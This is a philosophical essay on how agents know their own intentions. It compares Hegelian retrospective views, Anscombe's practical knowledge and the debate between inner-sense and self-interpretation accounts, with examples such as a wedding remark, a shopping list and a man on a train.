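In Levine's last case, someone intends to be kind but is subtly mocking. Suppose a woman tells her brother-in-law that his speech at a wedding was "so brave". She thinks she is encouraging him. The rest of the table hears mockery, and her husband tells her so on the drive home. She is indignant at first, but then admits that he is right.

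Levine argues that Brandom's mechanism can't explain the case of the woman who thought she intended to be kind but mocked someone. Her mockery didn't make an intention to be kind more specific in the way that swimming makes an intention to cross a river more specific. Levine calls this self-deception, because when she spoke she already had a different intention from the one she thought she had. He notes that many of Pippin's examples are similar, as when someone believes an intention is truly her own although other members of her group controlled how she formed it.

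If Levine has described the case correctly, it supports the epistemic retrospective thesis, because the woman learns what she intended only after she has acted. It also counts against the constitutive thesis, because if the reaction at the table had made her intention a mocking one, she would have had nothing to deceive herself about while she was speaking.

Levine says that others can recognize the mockery because they know the woman's character from other things she has said and done. In his view, she can't distinguish her real intention from her apparent one by herself. That is probably too strong, since she might have noticed on her own that she enjoyed seeing her brother-in-law blush. Levine also allows that self-deception comes in degrees, and that the wish to be kind can soften the mockery. A woman who had set out to mock him would probably have chosen a sharper word.

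The people at the table could also be mistaken. She may be clumsy, or "brave" may be high praise where she grew up. In either case, her brother-in-law felt mocked but she didn't intend to mock him, just as the woman at the switch didn't intend to alert a burglar. Her confession in the car is some evidence that the others were right, though after a long wedding she may have admitted to something that wasn't true.

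### Laitinen's objection and a reply

These cases are confusing partly because people ask several different questions about an action and expect a single answer. Laitinen (2004), in *Hegel on Intersubjective and Retrospective Determination of Intention*, distinguishes four perspectives on human action. Imagine a shopkeeper who refuses to pay a new tax because she can't afford it. Laitinen's "moral" perspective is her own understanding of what she is doing as she refuses, and it separates her action from the rest of her deed. She takes a second perspective years later, when she asks whether she was justified and whether the refusal expressed her true goals. Her neighbours take a third, judging her by their community's practices, and may call her a cheat or a patriot. Finally, a Hegelian historian may regard her refusal as a small step in the progress of Reason through world history.

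Laitinen concludes that Taylor and Pippin are right about the role of hindsight in how agents become aware of their actions, accept them as their own and justify them. But he denies that hindsight or other people determine the intention in the action. The agent forms that intention herself, before or while she acts. If the shopkeeper later takes pride in having defied the government, her pride may change what the refusal means to her. As Laitinen remarks in a note, such a later change doesn't affect what the intentions were to begin with.

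He gives agents no such privilege over results. Critics and audiences have as much say as an author about what a text turned out to be. This is a sensible way to divide the dispute about the bad poem. The readers may be right that it is bad, and even that it is bitter, but they need further evidence to tell the poet that he meant it to be.

Laitinen also thinks that Hegel considers retrospective determination in the *Phenomenology* without adopting it, and that the distinction between deed and action in the *Philosophy of Right* expresses his mature view. Levine has a similar doubt about one of the passages that Brandom relies on, where Hegel writes that action "alters nothing and opposes nothing". Levine thinks Hegel is describing an outlook that he goes on to criticize. If so, part of Brandom's theory rests on a position that Hegel rejected.

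A philosopher who published a reply to Laitinen reads the *Philosophy of Right* differently. On this reading, hindsight and other people's views often constrain, and sometimes determine, the true intention behind an action, even when this contradicts the agent's own earlier description. The philosopher suggests that this might be a kind of externalism about intentions, comparable to externalism about justification. On that view, whether someone is justified in a belief can depend on facts she isn't aware of, such as how reliable her eyesight is.

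Outside facts do seem to constrain intentions. A man who fires a loaded gun at someone's chest can't plausibly say that he intended only to bend his finger. But externalism about justification doesn't support the idea that *later* facts determine intentions. A woman's eyesight is reliable or unreliable when she looks, and an optician who examines her the following week can only find out how good it was. By analogy, facts outside an agent's mind may help determine what she intends, but they would be facts that already hold when she acts.

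Dudley Knowles takes a middle position between the view that agents are always fully aware of their intentions and the view that they learn all of them from their public actions. Laitinen cites him to show that nobody has to choose between these extremes. Knowles believes that agents have privileged access to their intentions, but he doesn't claim that they always know them, or that they always know them by introspection. For example, he could learn from someone's criticism that he had intended to spite another person and had hidden this from himself. But people generally act with full awareness of their intentions, and they only occasionally work out what they were doing from their behaviour, as when someone else's remark makes them think again.

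This fits the remark at the wedding very well, since people would rather not find spite or mockery in themselves. It also suggests that other exceptions are likely to involve aims people don't want to admit to themselves. The traveller has no comparable reason to hide from herself that she wants to cross a river, so it would be surprising if she learned of it from a friend.

### Intentions that leave something open

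Brandom could object that examples about hands, switches and rivers are too simple. He says the best examples of action are long processes such as building a house, writing a book or passing a law, in which people keep revising their plans while pursuing the same goal. Suppose a woman sets out to write a book about her father. Three years later she publishes a history of the town where he worked, in which he appears in two chapters. She sincerely says, "This is the book I was trying to write all along."

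But the finished book probably did not fix what she intended in the first week. Other books, including a straightforward biography, would have fulfilled that intention equally well, and she might have said the same thing about any of them. Her remark makes better sense in terms of Laitinen's distinction, as a way of accepting the result as her own. Meanwhile, she had more definite intentions, such as to visit the archive or to cut the chapter on the war, and she knew about each one at the time.

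The general test is whether a later event changes what would count as carrying out the earlier intention. Someone who raises a hand to one height would not have failed by raising it to another, and the poet who wrote "ash" could have written "dust" and still carried out his project. So the constitutive thesis fails for most of the cases its defenders use. The epistemic thesis does better, because people can hide an aim like mockery from themselves, but it also fails in the cases of crossing a river and turning on a light.

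Brandom's comparison with pronouns is exactly right for one kind of intention, though. A diner tells her friend "I'll have whatever you're having" before he has looked at the menu. He then chooses the trout, so if the waiter brings her lamb, she hasn't got what she intended to have. Her friend's choice fixed part of her intention after she had formed it, and she couldn't have known that part until he chose, although she did know that she was leaving the choice to him.

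## Knowing what one is doing without observing it

A diner giving a waiter her order knows that she is ordering dinner, and she doesn't learn this by listening to herself. Anscombe called this kind of knowledge practical knowledge and based her account of intentional action on it. If she is right, agents usually know what they are doing, and for what purpose, while they are doing it.

### The question "Why?"

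For Anscombe, someone is doing something intentionally if we can ask her "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason in reply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains when the question doesn't apply. The agent may be unaware that she is doing the thing. She may be aware of it only because she noticed, as people notice that they are humming. Or she may know it without having noticed, but can at best guess why she is doing it. Anscombe also excludes reactions such as gasping at the hiss of a snake, which have a mental cause but which nobody performs for a reason.

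The philosopher Sarah Paul gives an example in an interview with Marshall, in *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*. A man is standing on your foot, and you ask what he thinks he's doing. If he replies that he now sees he is standing on it, he wasn't doing so intentionally, because if he had been, he wouldn't have needed to look.

Asking the same question also shows how an action is organized. In an example from Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* (2015), a woman called Vashti is moving her hand to crack an egg, which she is doing to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Someone could make the same movements while preparing an omelette, or lunch, so the movements alone don't determine what Vashti is doing. Schwenkler, following Anscombe, holds that her own understanding of them does.

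That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Vashti must *know* what she is doing. Her wish for a soufflé and her belief that this is how to start one might organize her movements just as well, which is roughly what Davidson thought.

Anscombe says that agents have this knowledge "without observation". Her first example is the position of one's limbs, which Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces to Wittgenstein's late writings. A man can usually say whether his knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Anscombe thinks it makes sense to call this knowledge because he could be wrong. Richard Moran, in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2004), thinks the example is a poor guide to practical knowledge, because a man's awareness that his knee is bent does nothing to bend it. By contrast, Vashti's awareness that she is making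 a soufflé is a large part of why there will be one.

### Two lists

A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd for him to try to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. Anscombe, borrowing a remark from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus, says that a mistake like the shopper's is in the performance and not in the judgment.

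Schwenkler points out that the two kinds of thought also have different effects while the man is still in the shop. If he means to buy butter and realizes that he has picked up margarine, he will put it back and look for butter. If he had picked up the packet only to see what it was, he would change only his belief about what he was holding. His thought "I'm getting butter" is practical because he uses it to guide what he does.

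The lists also count against the constitutive retrospective thesis. If what the shopper brought home determined what he had intended, then he intended to buy margarine and made no mistake. An entry such as "something nice for Sunday" would leave him a choice to make at the counter, but he would make it knowingly, as the poet did when he chose "ash".

### "The cause of what it understands"

A shopping list doesn't show what is actually in the basket, so comparing practical knowledge to a list doesn't explain how it can be knowledge of what the agent is doing. Anscombe's explanation relies on Thomas Aquinas's phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". An architect's knowledge of a house comes before the house, and the builders make the house match it, whereas a visitor learns about the house by looking at it. Aquinas thought that God knows the created world in a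 way similar to the architect's.

Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He can't see the building and gets no reports on it, so he relies on a superhuman imagination instead, and he has to settle everything in the right sequence. She calls his knowledge of what is done practical knowledge.

On one common reading, Anscombe calls the agent's thinking a "cause" of the action because it gives the action its form. She doesn't mean that a thought occurs first and then sets the body moving. Frey (2023) argues along these lines that practical thought and reasoning constitute the way an action's parts make up a whole. Cracking the egg is part of making a soufflé because Vashti is cracking it for that purpose.

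Anscombe reports an example of Wittgenstein's that shows why this can't be the full explanation. He imagined leaves blowing about in the wind and saying "Now I'll go this way... now I'll go that way". Their thoughts match their movements perfectly but have no effect on where they go. Schwenkler therefore adds two conditions, which he finds in Aquinas. What the agent knows must be within her power, and her knowledge must serve to bring it about. This makes Anscombe's phrase much less mysterious. Vashti's grasp of what she is making explains why she separates the eggs, and why she would start again if the yolk broke.

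A sceptic could still say that the man directing the building knows only what the house is like *if* the workers have obeyed him. Anscombe replies with a simpler case, in which she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She asks whether she needed to add "if my intention is getting executed" when she said what she was writing.

Anscombe then considers that the chalk might have failed, and the next remark is that her knowledge would have been the same even then. Many readers have concluded from this that practical knowledge doesn't extend to what actually happens. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, argues that the remark belongs to an imagined objector. On her reading, if no words appeared on the board, Anscombe didn't know what she was writing, because she wasn't writing anything. But she lacked this knowledge because the chalk failed, not because she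 misjudged the evidence.

This is the better reading, because knowledge of something that isn't so would be, in Anscombe's words, "a funny sort of knowledge". But this reading makes practical knowledge depend on whether the chalk works, which is awkward for anyone who wants such knowledge to be especially secure.

### The carbon copier

Davidson's objection to Anscombe applies even when the action succeeds. Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote his example of a man who presses hard on a page because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know, and has no confidence, that the writing is getting through to the last sheet. If it is, Davidson says, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally, and so he is doing something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it.

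The simplest reply is that the man's knowledge covers only what he intends, or what he is trying to do. Anscombe had already rejected the similar idea that an agent knows only her intention, and perhaps her bodily movement, without observation and learns the rest by observing. She called it "a mad account", because the only sense she could give to "willing" a result was staring at an object and willing it to move. Özaltun adds that such an agent would be a bystander to her own results, like someone whose imaginings usually happen to come true.

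That seems too harsh. The man with the carbon paper isn't a bystander, because he is pressing hard so that the writing will get through. The reply also preserves what matters most to the dispute over retrospective self-knowledge, which is that he can say, without looking, that he is trying to make ten copies. When he lifts the last sheet, he will learn whether he has succeeded, but not what he was trying to do. The example therefore counts against Anscombe's claim about actions without supporting the epistemic retrospective thesis about intentions.

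Another reply is that the knowledge extends to what happens, provided that all goes well. This works for Anscombe at the blackboard, who knows what she is writing if the chalk works. It doesn't help with the carbon copies, because the man has doubts even when all goes well. Someone who gives this reply must say that he ​succeeds too much by luck to be making the copies intentionally. Schwenkler finds this unintuitive, since people ordinarily require less reliability for intentional action than for knowledge. A darts player who aims for the bullseye and hits it has hit it intentionally, even if she usually misses.

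Michael Thompson defends Anscombe by describing the case more fully. Normally the man would check the sheets, remove the good copies and write again on the rest until he had ten. He is making ten copies all along and knows it, and he looks only to find out whether he has finished. This description fits someone with time and plenty of paper, but not a man who has one form and one chance to sign it.

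Schwenkler concludes that people can act intentionally without practical knowledge of what they are doing. He adapts Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's cistern, supposing that there are two identical pumps, one of which supplies a different building. The man happens to notice only the right one. He fills the cistern intentionally and correctly believes that he is filling it, but he doesn't know it, because he could easily have picked the other pump. If nine out of ten pumps had led to the house, his belief might have counted as knowledge.

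In another version, the man has a device that shows how much poison is in the water supply, and he knows that he is poisoning it because he can see the level rising. Anscombe would say that this knowledge is not practical, since he gets it by observation. Schwenkler replies that the man uses this knowledge to guide what he is doing, as the shopper does when he checks the packet. In his view, Anscombe modeled human action too closely on God's, because people work with things they didn't create, such as pipes and paper, and often need to look to see what they are doing.

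This reply is the most convincing. On this view, agents may not always know what they are intentionally doing, but when they do, that knowledge guides their actions. The view also implies that agents will lack this knowledge when success depends on things they can't control or check.

### Making up one's mind

We still need to explain how an agent knows what she intends before she has started. Moran begins with belief. When someone asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather, not about her mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about herself to a question about the world. Moran thinks that a person can normally say what she is doing or intends to do in a similar way, by considering what there is reason to do. If her cousin asks whether she intends to come to the party, she considers whether to go, and once she has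 decided, she knows what she intends.

In a passage Schwenkler quotes, Moran argues that there would be no point in deliberating for a person who regarded it as an open question whether her deliberation would determine what she did. Someone who waited to see what she would do about the party would be treating herself as she treats the weather. This also explains how the woman who planned to resign could know her intention by making up her mind, without any action to learn it from.

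Paul objects that people's intentions don't follow their reasons closely enough. A woman may have several equally good ways to spend Saturday and intend only one of them. She may also intend to have a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. Paul suggests that people look instead to their decisions, which settle what they intend when their reasons don't. This sensible amendment keeps Moran's main insight that people know their intentions by forming them.

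However, transparency works only for present intentions. A woman who wonders whether she meant to mock her brother-in-law last night can't find out by deciding whether to mock him now. At most she can remember what she decided, and she may not have decided anything. The cases that best support the retrospective view are mostly of this kind.

### Intention as a kind of belief

David Velleman and Kieran Setiya explain an agent's knowledge by identifying intentions with beliefs about what she will do. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler defend a strong version of this view, on which intending to do something is simply believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. If so, a woman who intends to go to the party already believes that she will go and doesn't need a second step to find out.

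Believing something before there is evidence for it may seem irrational, and she had little evidence that she would go until she decided to. A defender can answer that she believes she will go because she means to make it true, so she isn't guessing about an independent fact.

Paul thinks the identification is mistaken, because someone can intend to quit smoking without believing that she will. The intention does rule out making no attempt at all, or refusing to take steps that she knows are necessary. Similarly, a 2015 handout from MIT's seminar on self-knowledge points out that a driver can say "I intend to get gas on my way home, although I might forget" without contradicting himself.

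Side effects raise a further difficulty. A woman who decides to walk to work in the rain believes both that she will walk and that she will get soaked, but she intends only to walk. Marušić and Schwenkler could say that she bases the first belief on her reasons for walking and the second on evidence that the rain will soak her. That seems a fair answer. The smoker is a harder case for them, because she doesn't believe that she will quit, and it would be false to say that she doesn't intend to.

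### Paul's inferential account

Paul (2009), in *How We Know What We're Doing*, treats intention and belief as distinct and claims that people infer what they are doing from what they intend. A man who intends to write a letter, and has no reason to expect trouble, concludes that he is writing one. He makes the inference too quickly to notice it. Paul thinks it becomes noticeable only when it fails, as with a driver who takes his usual route home on autopilot and has no beliefs about flipping the turn signal.

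Her account easily explains the carbon-copy case. An intention is normally good evidence of what the agent is doing, but it is not good enough when he has reason to doubt his ability, circumstances or willpower. The man with the carbon paper has such a reason, so he knows what he intends to do but not whether he is doing it.

An agent relies largely on her decisions to learn what she intends in the first place. Suppose a woman says silently to herself, "Right, I'll ring him tomorrow." Paul thinks these words can be the decision itself, because the woman commits herself to ringing by saying them. They are also evidence of her intention, and much better evidence for her than for anyone who somehow overheard them. Paul thinks people interpret this evidence with the same general understanding of minds that they use on one another, though the evidence needn't include anything they have visibly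 done.

A decision is not conclusive evidence of an intention. According to the MIT handout, a decision can fail to produce an intention, and a record of not following through can outweigh the evidence the decision provides. A woman who has resolved every evening for a month to ring her father may eventually have to conclude that she never intended to. Her case gives the epistemic thesis some support, since she learns this from her conduct. But she is an exception, according to Paul's account, because for most people deciding to do something is a reliable way of coming to intend it.

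*Alienation or Regress* (2020) argues that any inferential account either leaves agents alienated from their own actions or leads to a vicious regress. A woman who said "I must be writing to my sister, since I decided to" would sound as if she were talking about someone else. A regress could start because drawing an inference looks like something an agent does. If she knows everything she does by inference, she will need another inference to know that she is drawing the first.

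Paul could reply that people needn't know that they are drawing these inferences, which would stop the regress. The charge of alienation is more serious, at least for simple tasks. But when tasks are difficult, people talk about themselves much as Paul's account would lead us to expect. They ordinarily say things like "I should finish by six" about their own work, and nobody thinks they are alienated from it.

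### Who has the last word

Anscombe and Hegel are closer than their reputations suggest, since neither thinks that someone who states an intention is describing an object she has found inside herself. Teichman quotes a note in which Wittgenstein contrasts "She's in pain", which gives information, with "I'm in pain", which expresses the pain, though Wittgenstein adds that this is "not quite right". Teichman thinks the contrast also holds for "I'm going to do it". Pippin similarly compares such statements to pledges. Anscombe also thinks that a witness in court who reports what a man was doing will very often choose the same description the man would have given.

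They differ when the witness and the man disagree. If Anscombe's man at the pump repeats his excuse that he is only doing his job, she suggests telling him that the poison is old and won't work. If he was telling the truth, he won't much care, but if he swears and goes to look for fresh poison, he was lying or fooling himself. He will also need a good explanation if he called a resident away just as she was about to notice something wrong with the water.

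Schwenkler notes that these tests are imperfect, because the man can hide his reaction or give up the plan when he hears the news. But they show that, in Anscombe's view, people can't determine their intentions just by saying what they are. What the man says has to fit how he guides what he is doing.

On the constitutive reading of Hegel, the people who question the man help to settle what he intended, whereas for Anscombe they can only discover it. If he goes to look for fresh poison, this is evidence that he was already trying to kill the people in the house, and he would have been doing so even if nobody had asked. Anscombe is more convincing, because the test would be pointless if he had no intention yet for it to reveal.

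### What an avowal is worth

An avowal is a self-report that commits the speaker to something, such as "I'm coming to fix your boiler." In *Sharing Non-Observational Knowledge*, Longworth (2019) explores the idea that testimony can pass on an agent's special knowledge of what they are doing. If a plumber knows without observation that he is fixing the boiler, a customer who accepts his word can know it too, without going to look.

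But the plumber can pass on only the knowledge he has. If the customer's nephew, who has only watched a video, says just as sincerely that he is fixing the boiler, the customer learns what he is trying to do but very little about whether the boiler will work. However sincere the speaker is, an avowal is a reliable guide to what will happen roughly to the extent that he has the ability and the will to carry it out.

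A lack of will gives more reason than a lack of ability to doubt what someone says he intends. The nephew's incompetence casts no doubt on his aim. But when a man announces for the fifth time that he is giving up drink on Monday, his friends may doubt both that he will do it and that he really intends to. On Paul's account, he should share their doubt, because he knows that his first four announcements came to nothing.

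A speaker can have both the power and the will to act and still be wrong about *why* she is acting. The woman who says she put the light on so that she could read had no difficulty turning it on, but that doesn't show that her stated reason is right. A version of Anscombe's test would be more useful, in which someone tells her that the bulb is too dim to read by. If she really meant to read, she will get a lamp. If she says "Never mind" and stays at the window, she probably had another reason.

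## Detecting an inner state or interpreting one's own behaviour

Some philosophers think agents detect their intentions, and others think agents infer them. Both groups hold that a definite intention exists before anyone asks about it, which the constitutive reading of Hegel denies. They disagree only about how the agent finds out what the intention is. On both views, telling the woman at the switch that her bulb is too dim to read by can reveal her reason only if she already had one.

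### An inner sense

Suppose a man sits on a train with his eyes closed, intending to get off one stop early to buy flowers. If someone asks where he is getting off, he can answer at once, even though he has done nothing so far that would distinguish him from a passenger going to the end of the line.

The main reason to think that a passenger has a special way of finding out his own plans is that he knows more about them than the other passengers do. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich (2004) call it absurd to suppose that people who are sitting quietly work out their thoughts and plans from their own behaviour.

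John Locke compared the mind's awareness of its own workings to the senses and thought it could fairly be called "internal sense". David Armstrong gave the idea a materialist form in 1968, describing introspection as one part of the brain scanning another. He concluded that introspection can go wrong because the scanning and the state it scans are separate events, so either could occur without the other.

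Nichols and Stich propose a simpler mechanism. They picture the mind as having a "Belief Box" and a "Desire Box", which stand for causal roles rather than parts of the brain. When the man believes that the florist closes at six, his Belief Box contains a representation with that content. A monitoring mechanism copies the representation, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and places the result back in the Belief Box. He now believes that he believes the florist closes at six. The mechanism needs no information about what beliefs are or how people act on them, and Nichols and Stich think it would be trivial to implement.

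Nichols and Stich say their monitoring mechanism would work in much the same way for intentions as for beliefs, but their sketch of the mind complicates this. It has one store for beliefs, another for desires, and a practical reasoning system that chooses a goal to act on and passes the decision to the systems that control movement. A man on a train might decide an hour ahead to get up when it slows down. If the mechanism is to copy his plan, his mind must store the plan until then. Nichols and Stich could add a store for plans, and Bratman's account of intention gives them a reason to. But a mechanism that copies beliefs reliably might still be less reliable with plans.

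Nichols and Stich also argue that the mechanism detects current states but doesn't explain or predict them. People have to work out why they acted by reasoning about themselves with the same general knowledge of psychology, or "theory of mind", that they use on others. If this knowledge is faulty, they will make mistakes about their own reasons.

So the mechanism might let the woman at the switch detect both her wish to read and her wish for the house to look occupied, but it couldn't let her detect which of these wishes she acted on.

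### Could a rational person be self-blind?

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued against the comparison with perception in a 1994 lecture on inner sense. An intelligent person can be blind, because objects exist whether or not she sees them. If people learned about their minds through an inner sense, it should also be possible for a rational person to lack that sense. Such a person, whom Shoemaker calls self-blind, would understand what beliefs and intentions are, but could learn about her own only as other people do, from what she says and does.

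Shoemaker argues that there couldn't be such a person. Suppose George is meant to be self-blind, and he believes it is raining. When a friend asks whether he believes this, George can see that "yes" is the sensible answer for anyone who takes it to be raining, so he says yes. He can also see that something is wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it", so he avoids it. He will use "I believe" just as everybody else does. Shoemaker concludes that we would have no reason to call him self-blind, and that a rational person who has a belief, and understands what beliefs are, needs no inner sense to know about it.

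A defender of detection can reply that George has only found another route to the right answer, much like Moran's transparency. People could have this route and a monitoring mechanism as well, just as a navigator who can calculate her position may also have a satellite receiver. This reply seems right, because Shoemaker's argument concerns what an ideally rational person could do without, and most people are not ideally rational.

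The argument is also weaker for intentions than for beliefs because, as Paul objected to Moran, reasons don't always settle what someone intends. If George has decided to take the 8:15 when the 8:40 would have suited him just as well, thinking about the trains won't tell him which one he chose.

A follower of Shoemaker could answer that intentions affect how people think. If George intends to take the 8:15, he will set his alarm for it and turn down a breakfast meeting that would make him miss it. He could hardly do this with no idea which train he was planning to catch. This is a good reply for plans that require preparation. But if George has nothing left to arrange, he still needs some access to the decision he has already made, possibly through memory, a monitoring mechanism or both.

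### Whose intention it is, and what it is

Someone who thinks "I intend to buy flowers" in the ordinary way can't be right that somebody has this intention but wrong about whose it is. It would make no sense for him to wonder whether the intention is someone else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Some other thoughts about oneself lack it. A man who sees a torn coat in a mirror in a crowded shop may think "My coat is torn" when the coat belongs to the man next to him. He is then right that a coat is torn but wrong about whose it is. The idea that people can't be wrong about their own intentions is a broader claim, but it gets some of its appeal from this immunity.

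The monitoring mechanism can explain this immunity without giving the man any special insight. It has access only to his own mind and inserts every copy into a frame that already contains "I", so it never has to identify a person and can't identify the wrong one.

However, the mechanism must copy the right content and choose the right frame. Suppose a man longs to tell his boss what he thinks of her, and the mechanism copies this wish into the frame "I intend to ___". He would sincerely report an intention he doesn't have. He would be mistaken about what kind of state it was, though not about whose it was. He could also be wrong about its content if the mechanism dropped a detail such as "unless she apologizes".

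The immunity also depends on how he forms the belief. He might find "flowers" scribbled in a diary and conclude that he was planning to buy some, when the diary and the plan are his wife's. A person who infers his intentions from outside evidence can therefore be wrong even about whose they are.

### Ryle and Bem

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, and by much the same methods, but with more evidence in their own case. A person is always present when she acts, and she hears what she says to herself as well as what she says aloud.

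Ryle denied that an intention is a hidden event. On his view, a man's intention to get off a train early consists partly in his being disposed to stand up as it slows and to be annoyed if the doors stick. He has these dispositions while he sits still, so he can have the intention before he acts. But it isn't obvious how he knows he has them. If his behaviour were his only evidence, he would have to get up before he could tell another passenger what he intended. Ryle therefore has to explain the man's knowledge mostly by his silent talk to himself.

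The psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea into self-perception theory, which he set out in 1967. According to Bem, people often infer their attitudes from their behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. Suppose someone asks a man whether he enjoys singing in the choir, and he has never thought about it. He recalls that he hasn't missed a rehearsal all year and that nobody makes him go, so he concludes that he must enjoy it. If the choir paid him well, his attendance would be much weaker evidence that he enjoyed it. An acquaintance who knew these facts could draw the same conclusions.

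Bem argued that people are in the position of an outside observer only to the extent that their inner cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret. A singer who feels a rush of joy whenever the basses come in doesn't need to infer from the number of rehearsals she attends that she enjoys the choir.

Bem focused mainly on attitudes such as liking, but his theory extends naturally to half-formed aims. A woman who notices that she has walked past her colleague's office four times this morning may say "I suppose I've been meaning to apologize". Her inner cues are probably weak, and she learns something new from her conduct. The epistemic retrospective thesis is most plausible in cases like this.

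The condition makes Bem's theory believable, but it also stops it from being a complete alternative to detection. The man on the train has no doubt about the flowers. The theory allows that he has a strong inner cue, but it doesn't explain what the cue is or how he gets from it to a belief about what he intends. A monitoring mechanism could explain both.

### Carruthers's argument

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, drops Bem's condition. He claims that people always interpret themselves, including when they seem to know at once what they think or intend. His argument has four main premises:

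1. People have a mind-reading faculty, which works out what others believe, want and intend from what they say and do.
2. This faculty gets its evidence from the senses and from events that resemble sensations, such as mental images and inner speech.
3. Beliefs, decisions and intentions are not events of this kind, so the faculty has no direct access to them.
4. People have no other mechanism for detecting their own beliefs, decisions and intentions.

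So the man on the train can know his intention only by interpreting sensory evidence. Perhaps he pictures the flower stall and hears the words "next stop" in his head. From these, his mind-reading faculty infers that he intends to get off, much as it would infer a companion's intention from a remark. Carruthers thinks this inference is quick and unconscious, so the man notices only the conclusion.

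This version of interpretation avoids an objection that Nichols and Stich made to earlier ones, which was that some theorists allowed people extra evidence about their own minds without explaining what it was. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, for instance, suggested that people might detect a vague "Cartesian buzz" of mental activity. Nichols and Stich saw that the beliefs and desires themselves would be a better source, but then people could copy them and would not need a theory. Inner speech solves this problem because it gives people much more evidence than their visible behaviour does, and it still needs interpreting.

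People interpret other people's speech without noticing it. Carruthers therefore seems right to give no weight to most people's objection that knowing their own plans doesn't feel like interpretation. The objection also does little to support the view that people detect their inner states, since Nichols and Stich, who hold that view, consider it obvious that people have no clear idea how they know their own minds.

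Some critics think the second premise allows too much introspection. Followers of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars hold that people have to interpret even their sensations, by applying a theory of the mind they share with others. If they are right, Carruthers is wrong to exempt sensations from interpretation, but his conclusion about intentions would still hold.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. If a monitoring mechanism is as simple as Nichols and Stich suggest, it wouldn't be surprising if people had one as well as a mind-reading faculty. Carruthers replies that the data don't support the evolutionary claims of accounts that include introspection. A mechanism also has to be useful, however easy it is to build. People can tell each other their plans without this one. A man can say "I'll be at the station at six" because he intends to be there, without first forming a belief about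 his intention.

Inner speech may also be missing when it is needed. Suppose the man on the train has thought only about his crossword for ten minutes, yet answers at once when the woman asks where he is getting off. Some people also report thoughts without words or images, though Carruthers doubts that these reports are evidence of such thoughts. In the train case, he could say that the question prompts the words "the next one", aloud or in the man's head, and that the man learns his plan by interpreting them.

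If that is what happens, a small-scale version of the epistemic retrospective thesis is true of nearly everyone. People would know what they intended only a fraction of a second after saying it, and the statement would play the role that the thesis gives to the action. This would lend little support to Hegel's view, because the man would still know his intention about the flowers before he left his seat, and nobody else would need to recognize what he was doing.

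Carruthers's account faces a further difficulty in explaining how people know what the words in their inner speech mean. A woman who knows two people called Tom may say to herself "I must ring Tom", and she normally knows which one she means without having to ask herself, though someone who overheard her might have to ask. Carruthers could answer that the thoughts that led her to say "Tom" are still active and bring the right interpretation to mind first. That is plausible, but it means her thoughts influence the interpretation directly, and not only through the sounds in her head. The more of this influence he allows, the closer he comes to saying that she detects her thoughts.

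### Can anyone consciously decide?

Paul thinks that saying "Right, I'll ring him tomorrow" in inner speech can itself be the decision to ring him. Carruthers can't accept this, because he allows that people can introspect their inner speech but denies that they can introspect their decisions.

He argues that a real decision settles what to do without further reasoning about whether to do it. The woman's words don't settle this by themselves, because she will ring only if she takes them to express a decision and also wants to carry out her decisions, or at least to be someone who does. Since the words lead her to act only through these further beliefs and desires, they can't be the decision. If she has decided to ring, she did so unconsciously, and the words are only evidence of that decision.

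This makes it hard to explain how a decision could settle anything from her point of view. When she says "Right, I'll ring him tomorrow", she stops going over the reasons and starts thinking about what to say. If the words were only evidence, she should wonder whether they were good evidence, as she might if her sister had said "You've obviously decided to ring him". People sometimes say "I think I've decided", but usually when they are still hesitating.

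The standard for a real decision also seems too strict. When a buyer signs a contract for a house, her signature binds her only because courts enforce contracts and people generally honour them. Yet the signature still seems to settle the sale, rather than just being evidence that something else settled it. Similarly, the woman's wish to stand by what she has told herself may be part of what makes her words a decision.

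If so, she can introspect at least some of her decisions as she makes them, and Carruthers's general claim is false. He could still be right about most other intentions. Many form without any announcement, and a woman who finds the words "I'll ring him tomorrow" going through her head may only be trying out the idea. She may need to interpret those words to know whether she intends to ring him.

### What misleading evidence should do

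Researchers disagree about whether evidence from child development can decide between the two accounts. Gopnik and her colleague Andrew Meltzoff argue that children begin to report their own desires and mistaken beliefs at about the same ages as they begin to report other people's, which would be expected if they used a single theory for both. Nichols and Stich dispute that the ages match so closely, and Carruthers thinks that developmental evidence can't settle the question.

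Illness is not much better as a test. If detecting one's own mental states and mind-reading are separate abilities, damage to one could leave the other intact. But a woman who lost her monitoring mechanism could still work out most of her intentions by reasoning about herself, so her loss would be hard to notice. Carruthers rejects claims that schizophrenia and autism show one ability damaged and the other intact.

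A better test is to give people misleading evidence about their own conduct. If people learn their intentions by interpreting evidence, evidence that would mislead an observer should mislead them too, unless they have better evidence. If they detect their intentions, the misleading evidence shouldn't affect their reports, because the mechanism copies the intention and doesn't use information about their behaviour.

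Suppose a woman at a residents' meeting raises her hand to ask a question just as the chair calls for votes in favour of a new fence. The chair counts her hand, and a neighbour asks why she supports the fence. On the detection account, she should say that she was trying to ask a question. On an interpretation account that relies only on behaviour, she should agree that she was voting for the fence and may even offer a reason for wanting it.

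Carruthers's account predicts that the woman will make her neighbour's mistake only when her inner speech and imagery are absent, forgotten or misleading. If she had been silently rehearsing her question, she would have evidence that he lacked, and she could correct him. If she resists the false evidence, that refutes the behavioural version, but it refutes Carruthers's account only if we can also rule out that she relied on inner speech or imagery.

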